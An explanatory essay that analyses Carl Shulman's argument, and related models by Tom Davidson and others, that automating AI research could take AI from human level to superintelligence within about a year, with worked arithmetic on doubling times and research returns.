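# Carl Shulman's argument that automated AI research could lead to superintelligence within about a year

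## What did Shulman claim, and where does the one-year figure come from?

Carl Shulman argues that once AI systems do much of the work of AI research, each improvement in AI speeds up the next one. If nobody slows this loop, he expects AI to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it within months. Other writers describing the same idea estimate that it would take about a year or less to get from human-level AI to superintelligence.

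Shulman is an independent researcher who studied philosophy at Toronto and Harvard and then law at New York University. In 2023 he advised Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk and global health, and was a research associate at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. Much of his thinking on the subject had not appeared in print, and its best-known statement is a seven- or eight-hour conversation with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who released it in two parts in June 2023. In *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, Patel said that many of his earlier guests had traced their biggest ideas to Shulman, especially on this topic.

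The underlying idea dates back to at least 1965, when the British statistician I. J. Good wrote that a machine able to outdo any human at every intellectual activity could also design better machines. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". Shulman built on this idea by looking for data on how fast such a process would run. About ten years before the interviews, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, he used figures mainly from Intel and other large chip makers to estimate how much extra research effort each gain in computing performance had required. In the interviews he applied the same method to AI software.

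### The terms of the claim

Human-level AI can do essentially all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. Many writers call it artificial general intelligence (AGI). Superintelligence far surpasses humans at essentially all those tasks. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI improves AI and each round of improvement comes faster than the last.

Software progress means better algorithms and training methods. Researchers measure it by how much less computing a new method needs to match an old result. Effective compute is physical computing multiplied by the efficiency of the software that runs on it, and a doubling time is how long a quantity takes to double.

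Suppose a laboratory owns 1,000 chips, and its researchers find a training method that reaches last year's test score with half the compute. Software efficiency has doubled, so the laboratory's effective compute now equals that of 2,000 chips running the old method. If efficiency doubles every eight months, the same 1,000 chips will do the work of 8,000 after two years, whereas if it doubles every month, they will do so after three months.

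Citing Epoch, a research group that collects data on AI, Shulman told Patel that hardware efficiency was doubling about every two years, spending on large training runs about every six months, and software efficiency in less than a year. He still expected software to lead the explosion, because a better algorithm can run immediately on every chip already in the data centre, while a better chip design helps only chips made afterwards, the first of which take months to arrive.

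He cautioned that the software figure partly reflects growth in hardware. More chips let researchers run more experiments, and some efficiency gains appear only when a laboratory can afford a very large model. The measured doubling time is therefore shorter than research labour alone would achieve.

### What he said about time

In the first interview, Shulman assumed a doubling time of eight months for software. He said that if AI tools made researchers 50% or 100% more productive, the doubling time might shrink to four months. The improved AI would then give a larger boost, perhaps 200%, and the next doubling would come even sooner.

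Patel later asked him what would happen once AI matched Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, at every task that matters for AI progress. Shulman answered that by the time AI is broadly human-level in every domain, the doubling time would be "more like four months, two months, going into one month". It would keep shrinking until AI researchers had used up the improvements that the existing hardware allows. When Patel asked whether AI would be superintelligent by then, Shulman replied, "Yeah, you're wildly super intelligent", and remarked that he was skipping over "the most important months in human history".

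In the first interview, Shulman used the phrase "less than a year" about robots. He was describing what follows the software explosion, when AI directs human workers and converts car factories to robot production. He thought the number of robots could then double in less than a year, and later in months. Listeners who remember him giving a one-year figure may well be remembering this passage.

Shulman came closer to giving a total duration in his second interview with Patel, *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*. He said that only competition gives anyone a reason to let the intelligence explosion happen "over a few months rather than a couple of years". If going slower could avert a 10% risk of catastrophe, he thought taking one, two or three years would be a clear win, because people could then follow events well enough to supervise and audit the systems. He also extended the series of doubling times to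 "four months, two months, one month, two weeks", and said that such growth exhausts itself very quickly as it meets physical limits.

Shulman described an unregulated transition as taking a few months, and he wanted it to take a few years instead. He did not explicitly give one year as the time from human-level AI to superintelligence in either interview. He also did not say exactly which event begins the "few months". He was discussing the late, dangerous stage at which AI has largely automated research, so counting from the first useful AI research assistants would give a longer period.

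A year later, in 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, an interview from June 2024, he again spoke in doubling times but started from a slower one. He supposed that software capabilities double in about a year under ordinary conditions, and that this might have fallen to "six months, three months, one month" by the time systems had roughly human-like capabilities. He was unsure how strong the loop would be with software alone. It might raise AI's effective abilities by several orders of magnitude without new chips, or the explosion might need more and better hardware to continue. He was more confident that a period of quite rapid growth would come one way or the other. In the second part of the interview, he told the host, Rob Wiblin, that a pause in AI development would be "much more impactful later on", which fits his wish in 2023 to spend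 extra time at the end of the process.

All these figures describe how long the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence takes, not when it starts. Shulman told Patel in 2023 that he put an unusually large share of his probability for advanced AI on the following ten years, because companies were increasing their spending faster than the economy could support for long. Someone could share that forecast and reject his account of the months after human-level AI, or accept that account and not expect human-level AI until 2060.

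### When the clock starts

Shulman argues that an intelligence explosion begins with AI systems well below human level. He watches for the point at which AI contributes about as much to AI research as the human staff do. A system that raises a laboratory's research output by 50% or 100% can start the explosion, even if it still fails at many tasks that people find easy, whereas a fax machine that makes office workers 0.1% more productive cannot.

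He gave examples of how weak systems could reach that point. A laboratory can run a cheap model thousands of times to match one worker, or ask it the same question repeatedly and take the most common answer. It can also have the model write programming exercises with automatic tests, attempt the exercises, and learn from the attempts that pass. AI could write a billion such exercises, which no company would pay its staff to do.

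Shulman told Patel that human-level AI comes "deep, deep into an intelligence explosion", and he supported this with a rough count. Chip factories in 2023 were making tens of millions of advanced AI chips a year. A chip running software as efficient as a human mind could work all 168 hours of the week, about four times as long as a person does, with more training than anyone could get in a lifetime and at the standard of the best people in the field. Shulman counted each such chip as equivalent to 40 or more existing workers. By that estimate, the research workforce would grow from tens of thousands to hundreds of millions.

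The count assumes that one chip is enough to run one mind, which the term "human-level" does not imply. If an AI system needed a thousand chips to match a professional, the same factories would supply the equivalent of hundreds of thousands of workers. That would still be a very large addition to AI research, though a thousand times smaller than the one Shulman described.

Shulman expected AI progress to speed up greatly before AI reached human level, and he counted that period as part of the intelligence explosion. "A jump from human level to superintelligence" therefore describes only the later part of what he had in mind. Good's argument began with a machine that already surpassed every human, so it didn't cover the progress leading up to that machine.

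How surprising the claim is also depends on when the year starts. AI abilities are uneven, so a system that has just caught up with human professionals at their last remaining strength will be far ahead of them at much else. It will also be able to copy itself and work without rest. Such a system is already part of the way to superintelligence, so getting there within a year seems less extraordinary. Much more progress has to fit into the year if it starts when AI first doubles a research laboratory's output.

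Shulman's definition of superintelligence is fairly modest. He said he would not assume "huge qualitative improvements" over human thinking, or that humans are very far from the best possible software. The superintelligence he describes has human abilities, but with far more intensive training and focus, much greater speed, and a very large number of copies. He estimated that the computing power behind a training run costing hundreds of billions of dollars could run tens or hundreds of millions of human-scale minds. His estimate of months does not straightforwardly apply to a stricter definition, such as a mind whose reasoning no human could follow.

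### Where the year comes from

The explicit figure comes from Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy who built a mathematical model of takeoff, the passage from AI with large economic effects to AI that surpasses humans. His best guess was that going from human-level AI to superintelligence would take less than a year. Shulman told Patel that Davidson's report "spun out of work I had done previously" and that he had advised on it, but that Davidson had carried it forward. This connection probably explains why people attribute the figure to Shulman.

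Davidson's year is the last stage of a longer forecast. According to a summary that a reader quoted in the comments of psychiatrist Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten (2023), Davidson expects AI to take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of all human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do 100%, "with significantly superhuman AIs within a year after that". That makes up to about four years from the 20% mark. Davidson's final year starts when AI can do every job, which is a later and stricter starting point than the one Shulman gave for his explosion.

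Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, brought a similar figure to a wider audience in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He wrote that hundreds of millions of automated AI researchers could compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less, and that AI would therefore move rapidly from human level to vastly superhuman. He equated a decade of progress with at least a 100,000-fold gain in software efficiency, which is about 17 doublings. If they all happened in one year, each would take about three weeks, which is between the one-month and two-week doublings at the fast end of Shulman's series.

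Aschenbrenner's year is the time he forecast for a 100,000-fold gain in software efficiency, whereas Davidson's is the time AI takes to get from one level of ability to another. The two coincide only if that gain is enough to turn human-level AI into superintelligence. Aschenbrenner thought it was, but a reader could accept his forecast of the gain and doubt that it would produce superintelligence.

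## How do faster and faster doublings add up to about a year?

Shulman starts from what he calls input-output curves, which compare the growth of a technology with the growth of the research effort behind it. His first example for Patel was computer chips. Over the period he considered, the computing that a dollar buys rose about a millionfold, while the research labour the industry needed rose 18-fold. A millionfold gain is about 20 doublings and an 18-fold rise is about 4.2, so each doubling of labour yielded between four and five doublings of computing per dollar.

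The figure of 18 comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), an economics paper that some people read as evidence that progress will peter out. It compares the number of transistors on a chip, which doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, with research spending by 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers, divided by the wages of highly skilled workers. Transistor count is a different measure from computing per dollar, but doubling every two years for 43 years gives 21 or 22 doublings, so Shulman's ratio still holds.

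The ratio depends on whose research spending is counted. Bloom and colleagues found that research effort rose 8-fold on their narrowest measure of the whole industry, 26-fold on a broad one and 347-fold at Intel alone. Those figures imply roughly 7, 4.5 and 2.5 doublings of output per doubling of effort, respectively. The Intel figure is probably too pessimistic, because Intel had only 0.4% of the industry's research spending in 1971 and much of its later growth came from winning a larger share of the business.

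Chips are also an unusually favourable case. Across the whole US economy, a doubling of research effort produced less than a third of a doubling in productivity. A feedback loop with returns like those would die out quickly, so the argument depends heavily on whether AI software resembles chips or the rest of the economy. Shulman gave less evidence for software. He cited work by Tamay Besiroglu and collaborators that applied the same method to AI models, and said that the number of people driving software advances took several years to double while the software improved faster than that. Later estimates of the returns vary considerably.

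### How the loop closes

The chip industry had to hire more people to design each new generation, because better chips did not do that work themselves, and it could never hire fast enough to speed up progress. Shulman argues that this changes when AI does the research, because a doubling of computing then gives "a doubling or better of the effective labor supply". The next improvement is harder and takes up part of the new labour, but the rest makes it come sooner. The closest precedent he could offer was the long-run growth of civilisation, in which inventions such as farming supported more people, who then invented more.

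Doublings speed up only if research labour grows faster than the work each doubling requires. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, imagine one AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two papers the software is twice as efficient, so the same hardware can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months, and if the one after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress slows down. If each doubling instead takes only 50% more papers than the last, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.1 months and so on, and any number of them fit within eight months.

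Patel doubted that copies of one AI would be worth as much as the same number of people, since a large human field contains a few geniuses and a million copies are all equally clever. Shulman replied that the link between research effort and progress has held over a wide range of data, and asked why it should break down at the field's current point. He also regarded the headcount as a lower bound, because a laboratory would use some of its computing for larger, more capable models, which would do the hardest work and delegate simple tasks to many small ones.

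Automating the work of Nvidia's ten thousand or more chip designers would also help, but less quickly than better software, because Nvidia has to send each new design to TSMC in Taiwan to be manufactured. In the second part of his conversation with Patel, Shulman gave the general rule that a sudden surplus of thinking goes first to uses that don't need much equipment. By that rule, it would go to software first, then to chip design, and later to chip factories and robots.

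On Shulman's account, the loop starts when AI makes researchers 50% to 100% more productive. Progress speeds up less at that stage than the simple model suggests, because people still do much of the work. When the boost grows from 100% to 200%, the effective workforce grows by only half, from twice to three times its original size. If the next improvement takes 30% more work, the larger workforce needs about 87% as long to make it as the last one took. Each doubling of software comes close to doubling the workforce only once AI does most of the work.

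Shulman estimated that AI would later add the equivalent of hundreds of millions of workers, counting each chip as 40 workers. Running continuously accounts for a factor of about four, so the other factor of ten has to come from the quality of the work. He compared this total with a 2023 workforce of perhaps a thousand people at DeepMind, a few hundred at OpenAI, and thousands or tens of thousands in AI research as a whole. The 80,000 Hours summary of the 2024 interview gave a more modest version, with the supply of outstanding AI researchers growing from 10,000 to 10 million or more.

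These numbers are too large to use directly in the arithmetic. Ten million chips at 40 workers each make 400 million workers, about ten thousand times a field of 40,000. If research sped up by the same factor, a software doubling that once took eight months would take 35 minutes. Shulman spoke of one month at that stage, which is only eight times faster. On his figures, nearly all the extra labour goes into something other than speed, such as harder problems, duplicated work, or waiting for the computing that experiments need.

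### Adding up the doublings

Shulman told Patel that each doubling of software efficiency takes perhaps 25% to 35% more effort than the last. The workforce has meanwhile doubled, so the next doubling takes 0.625 to 0.675 times as long as the last (1.25 to 1.35 divided by 2).

Eth and Davidson express this relationship as r, or research returns, which is the number of times software doubles each time the total research effort ever spent on it doubles. If each software doubling takes 1.25 times the effort of the one before, total effort also grows by a factor of 1.25 with each doubling, so it takes about 3.1 software doublings for total effort to double. At 1.35, it takes about 2.3. Shulman's figures therefore correspond to an r between 2.3 and 3.1.

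If each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took, the total time for infinitely many doublings is the length of the first divided by one minus that fraction. The table applies this formula to a first doubling of four months, the pace Shulman expected once AI was contributing heavily, and to one of eight months, his figure for ordinary progress.

| Extra effort for each doubling | r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Total if the first takes 4 months | Total if the first takes 8 months |
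|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3.1 | 0.625 | 10.7 months | 21 months |
| 35% | 2.3 | 0.675 | 12.3 months | 25 months |
| 41% | 2 | 0.71 | 14 months | 27 months |
| 59% | 1.5 | 0.79 | 19 months | 39 months |
| 78% | 1.2 | 0.89 | 37 months | 73 months |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | no acceleration | no acceleration |

Shulman's effort figure therefore gives "about a year" if the first doubling takes four months. He did not do this calculation in the interview.

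Most of the time goes into the first few doublings. If each doubling takes 30% more effort than the one before, the first five take 4 months, 2.6 months, 1.7 months, 1.1 months and about three weeks. Software is 32 times as efficient after ten months and 1,000 times as efficient after a little over eleven. Unless it were very close, a limit on how good software can become would therefore determine how far AI gets but hardly change how long it takes to get there.

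The total time is most sensitive to r when r is close to 1. If the first doubling takes four months, reducing r from 3.1 to 2 adds about three months to the total, while reducing it from 1.5 to 1.2 adds a year and a half. When r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, though the first few can still be quick. Eth and Davidson calculate that an r of 0.7 and a first doubling of one month would produce a 30-fold improvement in slightly less than a year, followed by much slower progress.

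With Shulman's returns, the total time is always about three times the length of the first doubling, so the starting pace matters as much as r does. His eight-month doubling time is close to most estimates of recent progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an analysis of 231 language models in which the training compute needed for a fixed result halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% range of 4.5 to 14.3. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that software improvements alone cut the price of running models about threefold a year, equivalent to a doubling in efficiency every seven and a half months.

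Other estimates are faster. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* allows for a gain of tenfold or more a year, but warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates by almost a factor of ten. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the fastest estimate, a halving every two months. That figure describes how quickly developers reduce the compute needed for abilities that some model already has, and it depends on subjective weights for different levels of ability, so using it as the pace of progress at the frontier would be risky.

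The starting pace also depends on the point from which one counts. Eth and Davidson begin when AI can do all the work of AI research, and suppose for illustration that software is then doubling in one month. With an r of 3, the next doublings take 19 days, 12 days and about a week, and the whole series lasts less than three months. Someone who counts from when AI first gives researchers a large boost could get two years with the same r.

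### What the sum leaves out

The sum holds the workforce fixed during each doubling and then doubles it all at once. In practice, a laboratory would adopt improvements as they arrived. If the workforce grows continuously, and the initial pace is one doubling every four months, Shulman's range falls from 10.7–12.3 months to about 8.5–10.2 months.

It also assumes that twice the labour gives twice the speed. This assumption fails when people working in parallel duplicate one another's efforts, which economists call "stepping on toes". Bloom and colleagues tested their results with an exponent of three quarters, under which doubling the researchers makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. If that discount is applied to both the past data and the loop, Shulman's figures give 13 to 16 months from a four-month start. Eth and Davidson expect less duplication among AI systems than among people, because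 copies can share what they know.

The most unrealistic assumption is that doubling times can keep shrinking. At 30% more effort per step, the seventeenth doubling would take three hours, too little time for any laboratory to train and test a new system. Shulman expected progress to slow eventually, so the sum is better read as an estimate of the time until that slowdown, provided the returns hold up until then.

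### Why his spoken figures are faster

Shulman's spoken sequence of eight, four, two and one months halves at every step. If those were successive doublings and the workforce doubled each time, research would not be getting harder at all. His figure of 25% to 35% more work for each doubling implies a slower acceleration. At 30%, software that first takes eight months to double would need 20 months to reach a pace of about one doubling a month, compared with 14 months in the spoken sequence.

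He may have been naming the pace at different stages rather than the length of each successive doubling. His wording fits this, since he said what the doubling time would be "by the time" AI reached a given level. Or the workforce may more than double at each step. To halve the time while the work gets 25% to 35% harder, research labour has to grow 2.5- to 2.7-fold. That could happen while AI is taking over tasks from people or laboratories are adding chips, and Shulman expected both. He was also speaking off the cuff, and may have halved the times because halving is easy to do aloud. The 25% to 35% is the better basis for an estimate because it includes the growing difficulty of research.

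### A gain that comes only once

Besides making new chips and improving software, companies can get more computing for AI by reallocating existing chips and factories from other uses. Shulman estimated that Nvidia accounted for about 7.5% of TSMC's revenue in 2021, certainly less than 10%, and that most of this was for non-AI chips, such as those for gaming. He concluded that redirecting existing factories could increase the output of AI chips more than tenfold.

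A tenfold increase is 3.3 doublings, which would take software more than two years at eight months each. But factories that already make AI chips cannot switch to them again, so any switching that companies have done since 2021 leaves less of this increase available for a later explosion.

Shulman used this mainly to explain how AI could reach the start of the loop. Training runs cost around $100 million at the time, and he thought redirecting factories and improving chips could support runs costing up to $100 billion. A trillion-dollar run would need new factories, which take years to build. If AI progress stalled before then, researchers would have to wait for ordinary economic growth to supply more computing power.

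Reallocation could also help during the explosion. Shulman pictured companies pooling their data centres, perhaps under government supervision, since twice the computing would let the community of AI researchers work twice as fast. In the simple model, ten times the chips would cut every remaining doubling to a tenth of its length. The real benefit would be smaller, because redirected factories would take months to deliver chips, and the series of doublings that starts at four months ends in about a year. The extra chips also would not change r, so if r is below 1, progress would surge and then still slow down.

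Patel asked whether the explosion could happen if chip technology stopped improving. Shulman answered that manufacturers could keep making the same design for longer and spread its development cost over many more chips. This is another one-time gain, which he thought might make computing ten times cheaper before the cost of electricity limited further savings.

### Why the end point is superintelligence

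A thousandfold gain in software efficiency might only let a human-level mind run on a thousandth of the computing power, which would not obviously make it superintelligent. For Shulman that is nearly enough, because he sees superintelligence as mostly human ability that AI can copy, speed up and train for far longer than any human lifetime. Each doubling of efficiency adds to it directly by allowing more copies or faster ones.

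He had some reason to expect large gains from training. He told Patel that DeepMind's work on how to divide computing between a model's size and its training data suggests that a network as large as a human brain would ideally learn for millions of years. Animals cannot do this, because a longer childhood means a greater chance of dying before they can use what they have learned. For an AI developer, the cost of more training rises only in proportion to the computing used.

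Shulman expected less from size alone. Brain size and cognitive ability correlate at about 0.25 to 0.3 in people, and by his rough calculation a brain twice as large would add two standard deviations of ability, about the distance from an average person to the top 2 or 3%. That is a large advantage but still within the human range, which fits his refusal to assume a great qualitative leap.

Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Shulman for 80,000 Hours in 2024, raised the objection that intelligence may have steeply diminishing returns. Because much of the world is chaotic, a mind with a hundred times the computing power of a human brain might be only slightly better at predicting events decades ahead. Shulman accepted this for some tasks. He guessed that an economy a trillion times larger might extend detailed local weather forecasts by a week or so.

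But he said that his argument hardly relied on such abilities. Japan produces far more than Singapore because it has many more people, and copies of AI workers would likewise add to output even if none were smarter than the best humans. He also made a modest allowance for the quality of the workers. Wages roughly double and then quadruple as people go from some high school to a degree and then to graduate study. He thought a million years of education would not multiply wages by 10,000, but found 4, 8 or 16 times the output of a typical graduate degree holder plausible.

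The reply is convincing about production but weaker about research, because a second factory is as useful as the first, while a second copy of a discovery adds nothing. Copies of an AI speed up AI research only if they can work on different problems and useful improvements remain to be found. So the comparison with Japan supports Shulman's claim that a large population of AI workers would be immensely productive, but his estimate of months still depends on the returns to software research.

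## How does Davidson's takeoff model support or qualify the argument?

Davidson's model quantifies the feedback loop that Shulman described, but it isn't independent confirmation of his argument. The model grew out of Shulman's earlier work, so where the two agree, they are largely using the same reasoning. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) credited Shulman with introducing many of the core ideas. The model is more useful for finding out which assumptions make the transition fast and how long the stages before human-level AI might last.

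Davidson mainly asks how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to being able to automate all of them. He counts a task as automatable only if companies could profitably adapt their work to the AI within a year and there is enough computing power to run all the copies they would need. AI at the 20% mark could add about $10 trillion a year to the world economy. He chose 20% as the starting point because a single success such as self-driving cars might account for 5%, and AI might already have transformed the economy by the time it could automate 50%.

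Davidson is measuring what AI could do, and companies may be much slower to use it. In his companion post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, he guessed that AI's abilities would cover this range in about three years but that deployment across the economy would take about ten. He expected shorter delays inside AI laboratories, which face less regulation and don't have to win over customers.

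### How the model works

The basic calculation divides a distance by a speed. The distance is how much more effective compute a developer needs to train AI that can do every cognitive task than to train AI that can do 20% of them. Davidson's best guess was 10,000 times as much, but he considered anything from 10 to 100 million times plausible.

The evidence for this figure is weak. OpenAI's GPT-3 language model used about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and Davidson guessed that two more improvements of that size might take AI from automating 20% of tasks to automating all of them, a gap of about 100,000-fold. Comparisons between brain size and intelligence suggested a gap of only 10- to 100-fold. But the gap could be larger than those comparisons suggest, because AI is much better at some tasks than others and might automate the first 20% long before the rest.

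In Davidson's model, speed is how fast the effective compute of the largest training run grows. Davidson calculates effective compute by multiplying software efficiency, computing per dollar and dollars spent. In a simple version without help from AI, effective compute grows about fivefold a year while developers are devoting a growing share of the world's chips to the largest run, and about 2.5-fold a year once they can't increase that share. At the average pace, a 10,000-fold increase takes eight years.

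The Full Takeoff Model adds the research process. Davidson estimated from past data that each doubling of cumulative research spending brings about 1.25 doublings of software efficiency and five doublings of computing per dollar. The hardware figure is close to the one Shulman used in his chip example. The software figure is about half the 2.3 to 3.1 implied by Shulman's remarks, partly because Davidson cautiously assumed that software for training human-level AI was doubling only every 2.5 years.

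AI then takes over part of the research. If it automates half the tasks, people can concentrate on the other half, which doubles total output. AI can also do far more work on its half than people did, so the total might rise as much as eightfold before the remaining human tasks limit it. Automating 20% of the tasks multiplies output by 1.2 to 2, and automating 75% multiplies it by 4 to 60.

With more realistic assumptions about human investment but no automation, the model gives a takeoff of about 12 years. The feedback loop from automation cuts this to about five years, with most of the acceleration near the end. In Davidson's simulations, the median doubling time for software is 2.4 years when full automation is five years away, 1.2 years when it is two years away, and about ten weeks when it is one year away. This supports Shulman's view that doubling times fall to a few months as AI approaches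 human level.

### How long the simulated takeoffs last

Davidson ran 10,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs. He then used his judgement to adjust the results, giving more weight to sudden jumps in ability and to practical delays. The table gives the number of years from 20% to full automation, for the whole economy and for software and hardware research.

| Percentile | Economy, simulated | Research, simulated | Economy, Davidson's own estimate | Research, Davidson's own estimate |
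|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.3 | 1 |
| 20th | 1.2 | 2.2 | 0.8 | 2 |
| 50th | 2.9 | 4.3 | 3 | 5 |
| 80th | 7.6 | 9.6 | 10 | 12 |
| 90th | 12.5 | 14.6 | 20 | 25 |

The research figures are longer because the count starts earlier. Davidson thought AI research might be easier to automate than the rest of the economy, so AI could already be doing much of that research by the time it can do 20% of all work.

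The simulated median of 4.3 years for research most closely matches the early part of Shulman's intelligence explosion, which begins when AI makes researchers 50% to 100% more productive. Davidson's post estimates that automating 20% of research tasks would speed up research by about 30%, and automating 40% by about 80%. Shulman's starting point therefore comes somewhat after Davidson's, which is 20% automation. Getting from there to human-level AI would still take years in the median run, and only the last stage would take months.

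Some simulated takeoffs last less than a year. In many of these, the distance is short and developers cover most of it by moving a larger share of the world's chips to the biggest training run, so the feedback loop is not the main reason for the speed. Shulman also described this one-time gain. Davidson estimated in 2023 that developers could increase that share 1,000- to 10,000-fold, but that only a 10- to 100-fold increase would be left by 2030. The later AI reaches the 20% mark, the less reallocation can shorten takeoff.

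The results also depend on how hard human-level AI is to build. Davidson assumed a median of 10^36 calculations to train it with 2020 algorithms. When he reduced this to about 10^31, the median takeoff fell from 2.9 to 1.7 years for the economy but only from 4.3 to 3.7 for research. Progress in all these runs is gradual, and Scott Alexander's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep to ski down.

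### From human-level AI to superintelligence

Davidson estimated that this last step would take less than a year. That estimate is separate from his simulated takeoff times, which stop at human-level AI, and it was not the main focus of his report. He argued briefly that human-level AI would increase the effort going into software research more than tenfold, while software was already doubling about once a year. He thought the first doubling after human-level AI would take a month or less.

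If research speeds up in proportion to effort and doesn't get any harder, ten times the effort produces ten doublings in a year instead of one, or about a 1,000-fold gain. But if the speed rises only with the square root of effort, because researchers working in parallel get in one another's way, it produces about three doublings, or a ninefold gain. With the slower 2.5-year doubling time that Davidson used in his takeoff model, there would be four doublings in the first case and a little over one in the second.

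Adding the feedback loop speeds up progress much more in the proportional case. With Davidson's software returns of 1.25 and a starting pace of ten doublings a year, each doubling takes 13% less time than the one before, and the whole series takes about nine months. Under the square-root rule, the first doubling takes nearly four months and each later one takes only about 7% less time than the last, so AI completes only three or four doublings in the first year.

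But a tenfold increase in effort may be far too low. Davidson calculated that by the time developers could train human-level AI, they would have enough computing to run about 10 trillion copies, compared with tens of thousands of people working on the most advanced AI software. Even under the square-root rule, a hundredfold increase in effort would produce ten doublings a year. However, the 10 trillion figure relies on his high estimate of the computing needed for training. He acknowledged that if training needed very little computing, developers might not have enough to run the number of copies required to speed up research much.

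None of these calculations shows how many doublings superintelligence requires. Davidson defines it by what AI can do, which doesn't correspond to a particular amount of effective compute. The nearest comparison is the previous step, from AI that can do 20% of tasks to AI that can do all of them. His best guess was that this step takes a 10,000-fold increase in effective compute, or about 13 doublings. If the next step were equally large, ten doublings of software would not quite be enough and three would be far too few, though more and better chips would make up some of the difference.

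Davidson accepted that software might be harder to improve by then, and that slow experiments or training runs lasting several months could hold back progress. He still expected superintelligence within a year unless people chose to go slower, which he thought they definitely should.

Davidson and Shulman reach similar durations from different assumptions. With Shulman's high research returns, takeoff lasts about a year if the first doubling takes four months. With Davidson's lower returns, the same start would take about 31 months in total. But Davidson's first doubling takes a month or less, so the total falls below eight months. His one-year estimate therefore depends on a large initial jump in research speed, while Shulman's depends more on the acceleration that follows.

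### Kannegieter's case for slower progress

Trent Kannegieter's *Review report of Davidson on takeoff speeds 2023* gives five reasons to expect human-level AI later than Davidson did. Kannegieter accepted the feedback loop, so most of his objections affect when the last stage begins more than how long it lasts.

Kannegieter argued that text written by AI could degrade the data used to train later models, and that models built like those of 2020 could not reason abstractly well enough for many jobs. Later reasoning models have made the second argument largely outdated. He also thought automation would add less to economic growth than Davidson assumed, leaving less money for research, and that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan could set chip supply back by about 20 months.

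Kannegieter's remaining objection bears most directly on Shulman's claim. He thought Davidson's model should have a much larger penalty for adding researchers who work in parallel. Changing the penalty's exponent from 0.7 to 0.1 delayed full automation from 2040 to 2045 on Davidson's best-guess settings. With an exponent of 0.1, doubling the number of researchers speeds up work by only about 7%, so even an enormous AI workforce would have a modest effect. A commenter who tried the same change with other settings got a delay of two or three years. The commenter also pointed out that the penalty shouldn't apply when AI makes every researcher twice as fast, because that doesn't add more people working in parallel.

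Davidson replied that the review made many good points, but he disagreed with parts of it. Kannegieter then accepted that investors could put a larger share of the economy into AI even if growth was modest, and that new talent would partly offset the duplication of effort. He also agreed that better synthetic data would help with his concern about data quality, provided it represented the real world accurately.

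### What measurements of software returns show

Eth and Davidson later examined a narrower case in which AI can do all AI research but the number of chips stays fixed. They expected laboratories to have a large AI workforce from the start, because training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. They estimated that the computing power used to train a leading model in 2025 could run hundreds of thousands of copies, and that within a few years it could run millions. They allowed that early systems might need thousands of seconds of computing to match one second of a human expert's thought, in which case ten million copies would initially do the work of only a few thousand experts.

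Progress then keeps accelerating only if r, the measure of research returns, is above 1. Much of the evidence on r comes from Epoch AI. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) surveys ways to estimate research returns and applies them to several kinds of software. Its results are below, along with the central estimates that Eth and Davidson cite.

| Kind of software | Central estimate of r | Measure of research effort | Measure of progress |
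|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish chess engine | 0.83 | Tests of proposed changes to the program | Gains in playing strength, converted into computing time |
| Linear programming, used for planning problems | 1.1 | Number of authors publishing in the field | Average growth in solver efficiency |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | Number of authors publishing in the field | Average growth in training efficiency |
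| Reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error | 1.6 | Number of authors publishing in the field | Average growth in how well systems learn from limited data |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 | Number of authors publishing in the field | Average growth in solver efficiency |

Chess has the best data, because Stockfish's developers record every test and measure the gain from each improvement. The chess estimate has a standard error of 0.15, so the true value could be slightly above 1. For each of the other four fields, Epoch AI had only one average rate of progress, which it combined with the growth in the number of authors. The range for computer vision is 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* therefore puts more weight on chess and concludes that the data are not strong evidence that software alone could sustain an explosion.

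Some of the measurements are also only indirect evidence about the size of an AI workforce, which grows when each copy takes less compute to run. The computer vision data track the compute needed for training, and the reinforcement learning data track how much experience a system needs. Eth and Davidson argue that the compute needed to train models and the compute needed to run them have fallen at similar rates. They also note that developers can use more efficient training to build more capable models, which might help research more than extra copies would.

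Eth and Davidson estimate that r for AI software is between 1 and 4, higher than most of the direct measurements. They reason that the measurements leave out progress from work done on a model after its main training, such as fine-tuning it or giving it tools, and from the appearance of entirely new abilities. They suggest that each of these might raise r by up to a factor of two. Both adjustments are plausible, but they are rough guesses, and they account for much of the difference between a value close to 1 and one well above it.

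This difference greatly affects Shulman's timing. If the first doubling takes four months, the computer vision estimate of r = 1.4 gives a total of about 22 months, while the chess estimate gives no acceleration. If both of Eth and Davidson's adjustments applied in full to the computer vision estimate, r would be 5.6 and the total would be about nine months.

They also accept that r must eventually fall to zero as software approaches the best that a fixed number of chips can support. They see no good reason to think this ceiling lies just above human level, since humans are probably only the first animals clever enough to do science. They expect that training the first AI able to automate AI research will take far more computation than a human brain performs while growing up, which would leave considerable room for improvement. Overall, they consider a software-only explosion "at least decently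 likely".

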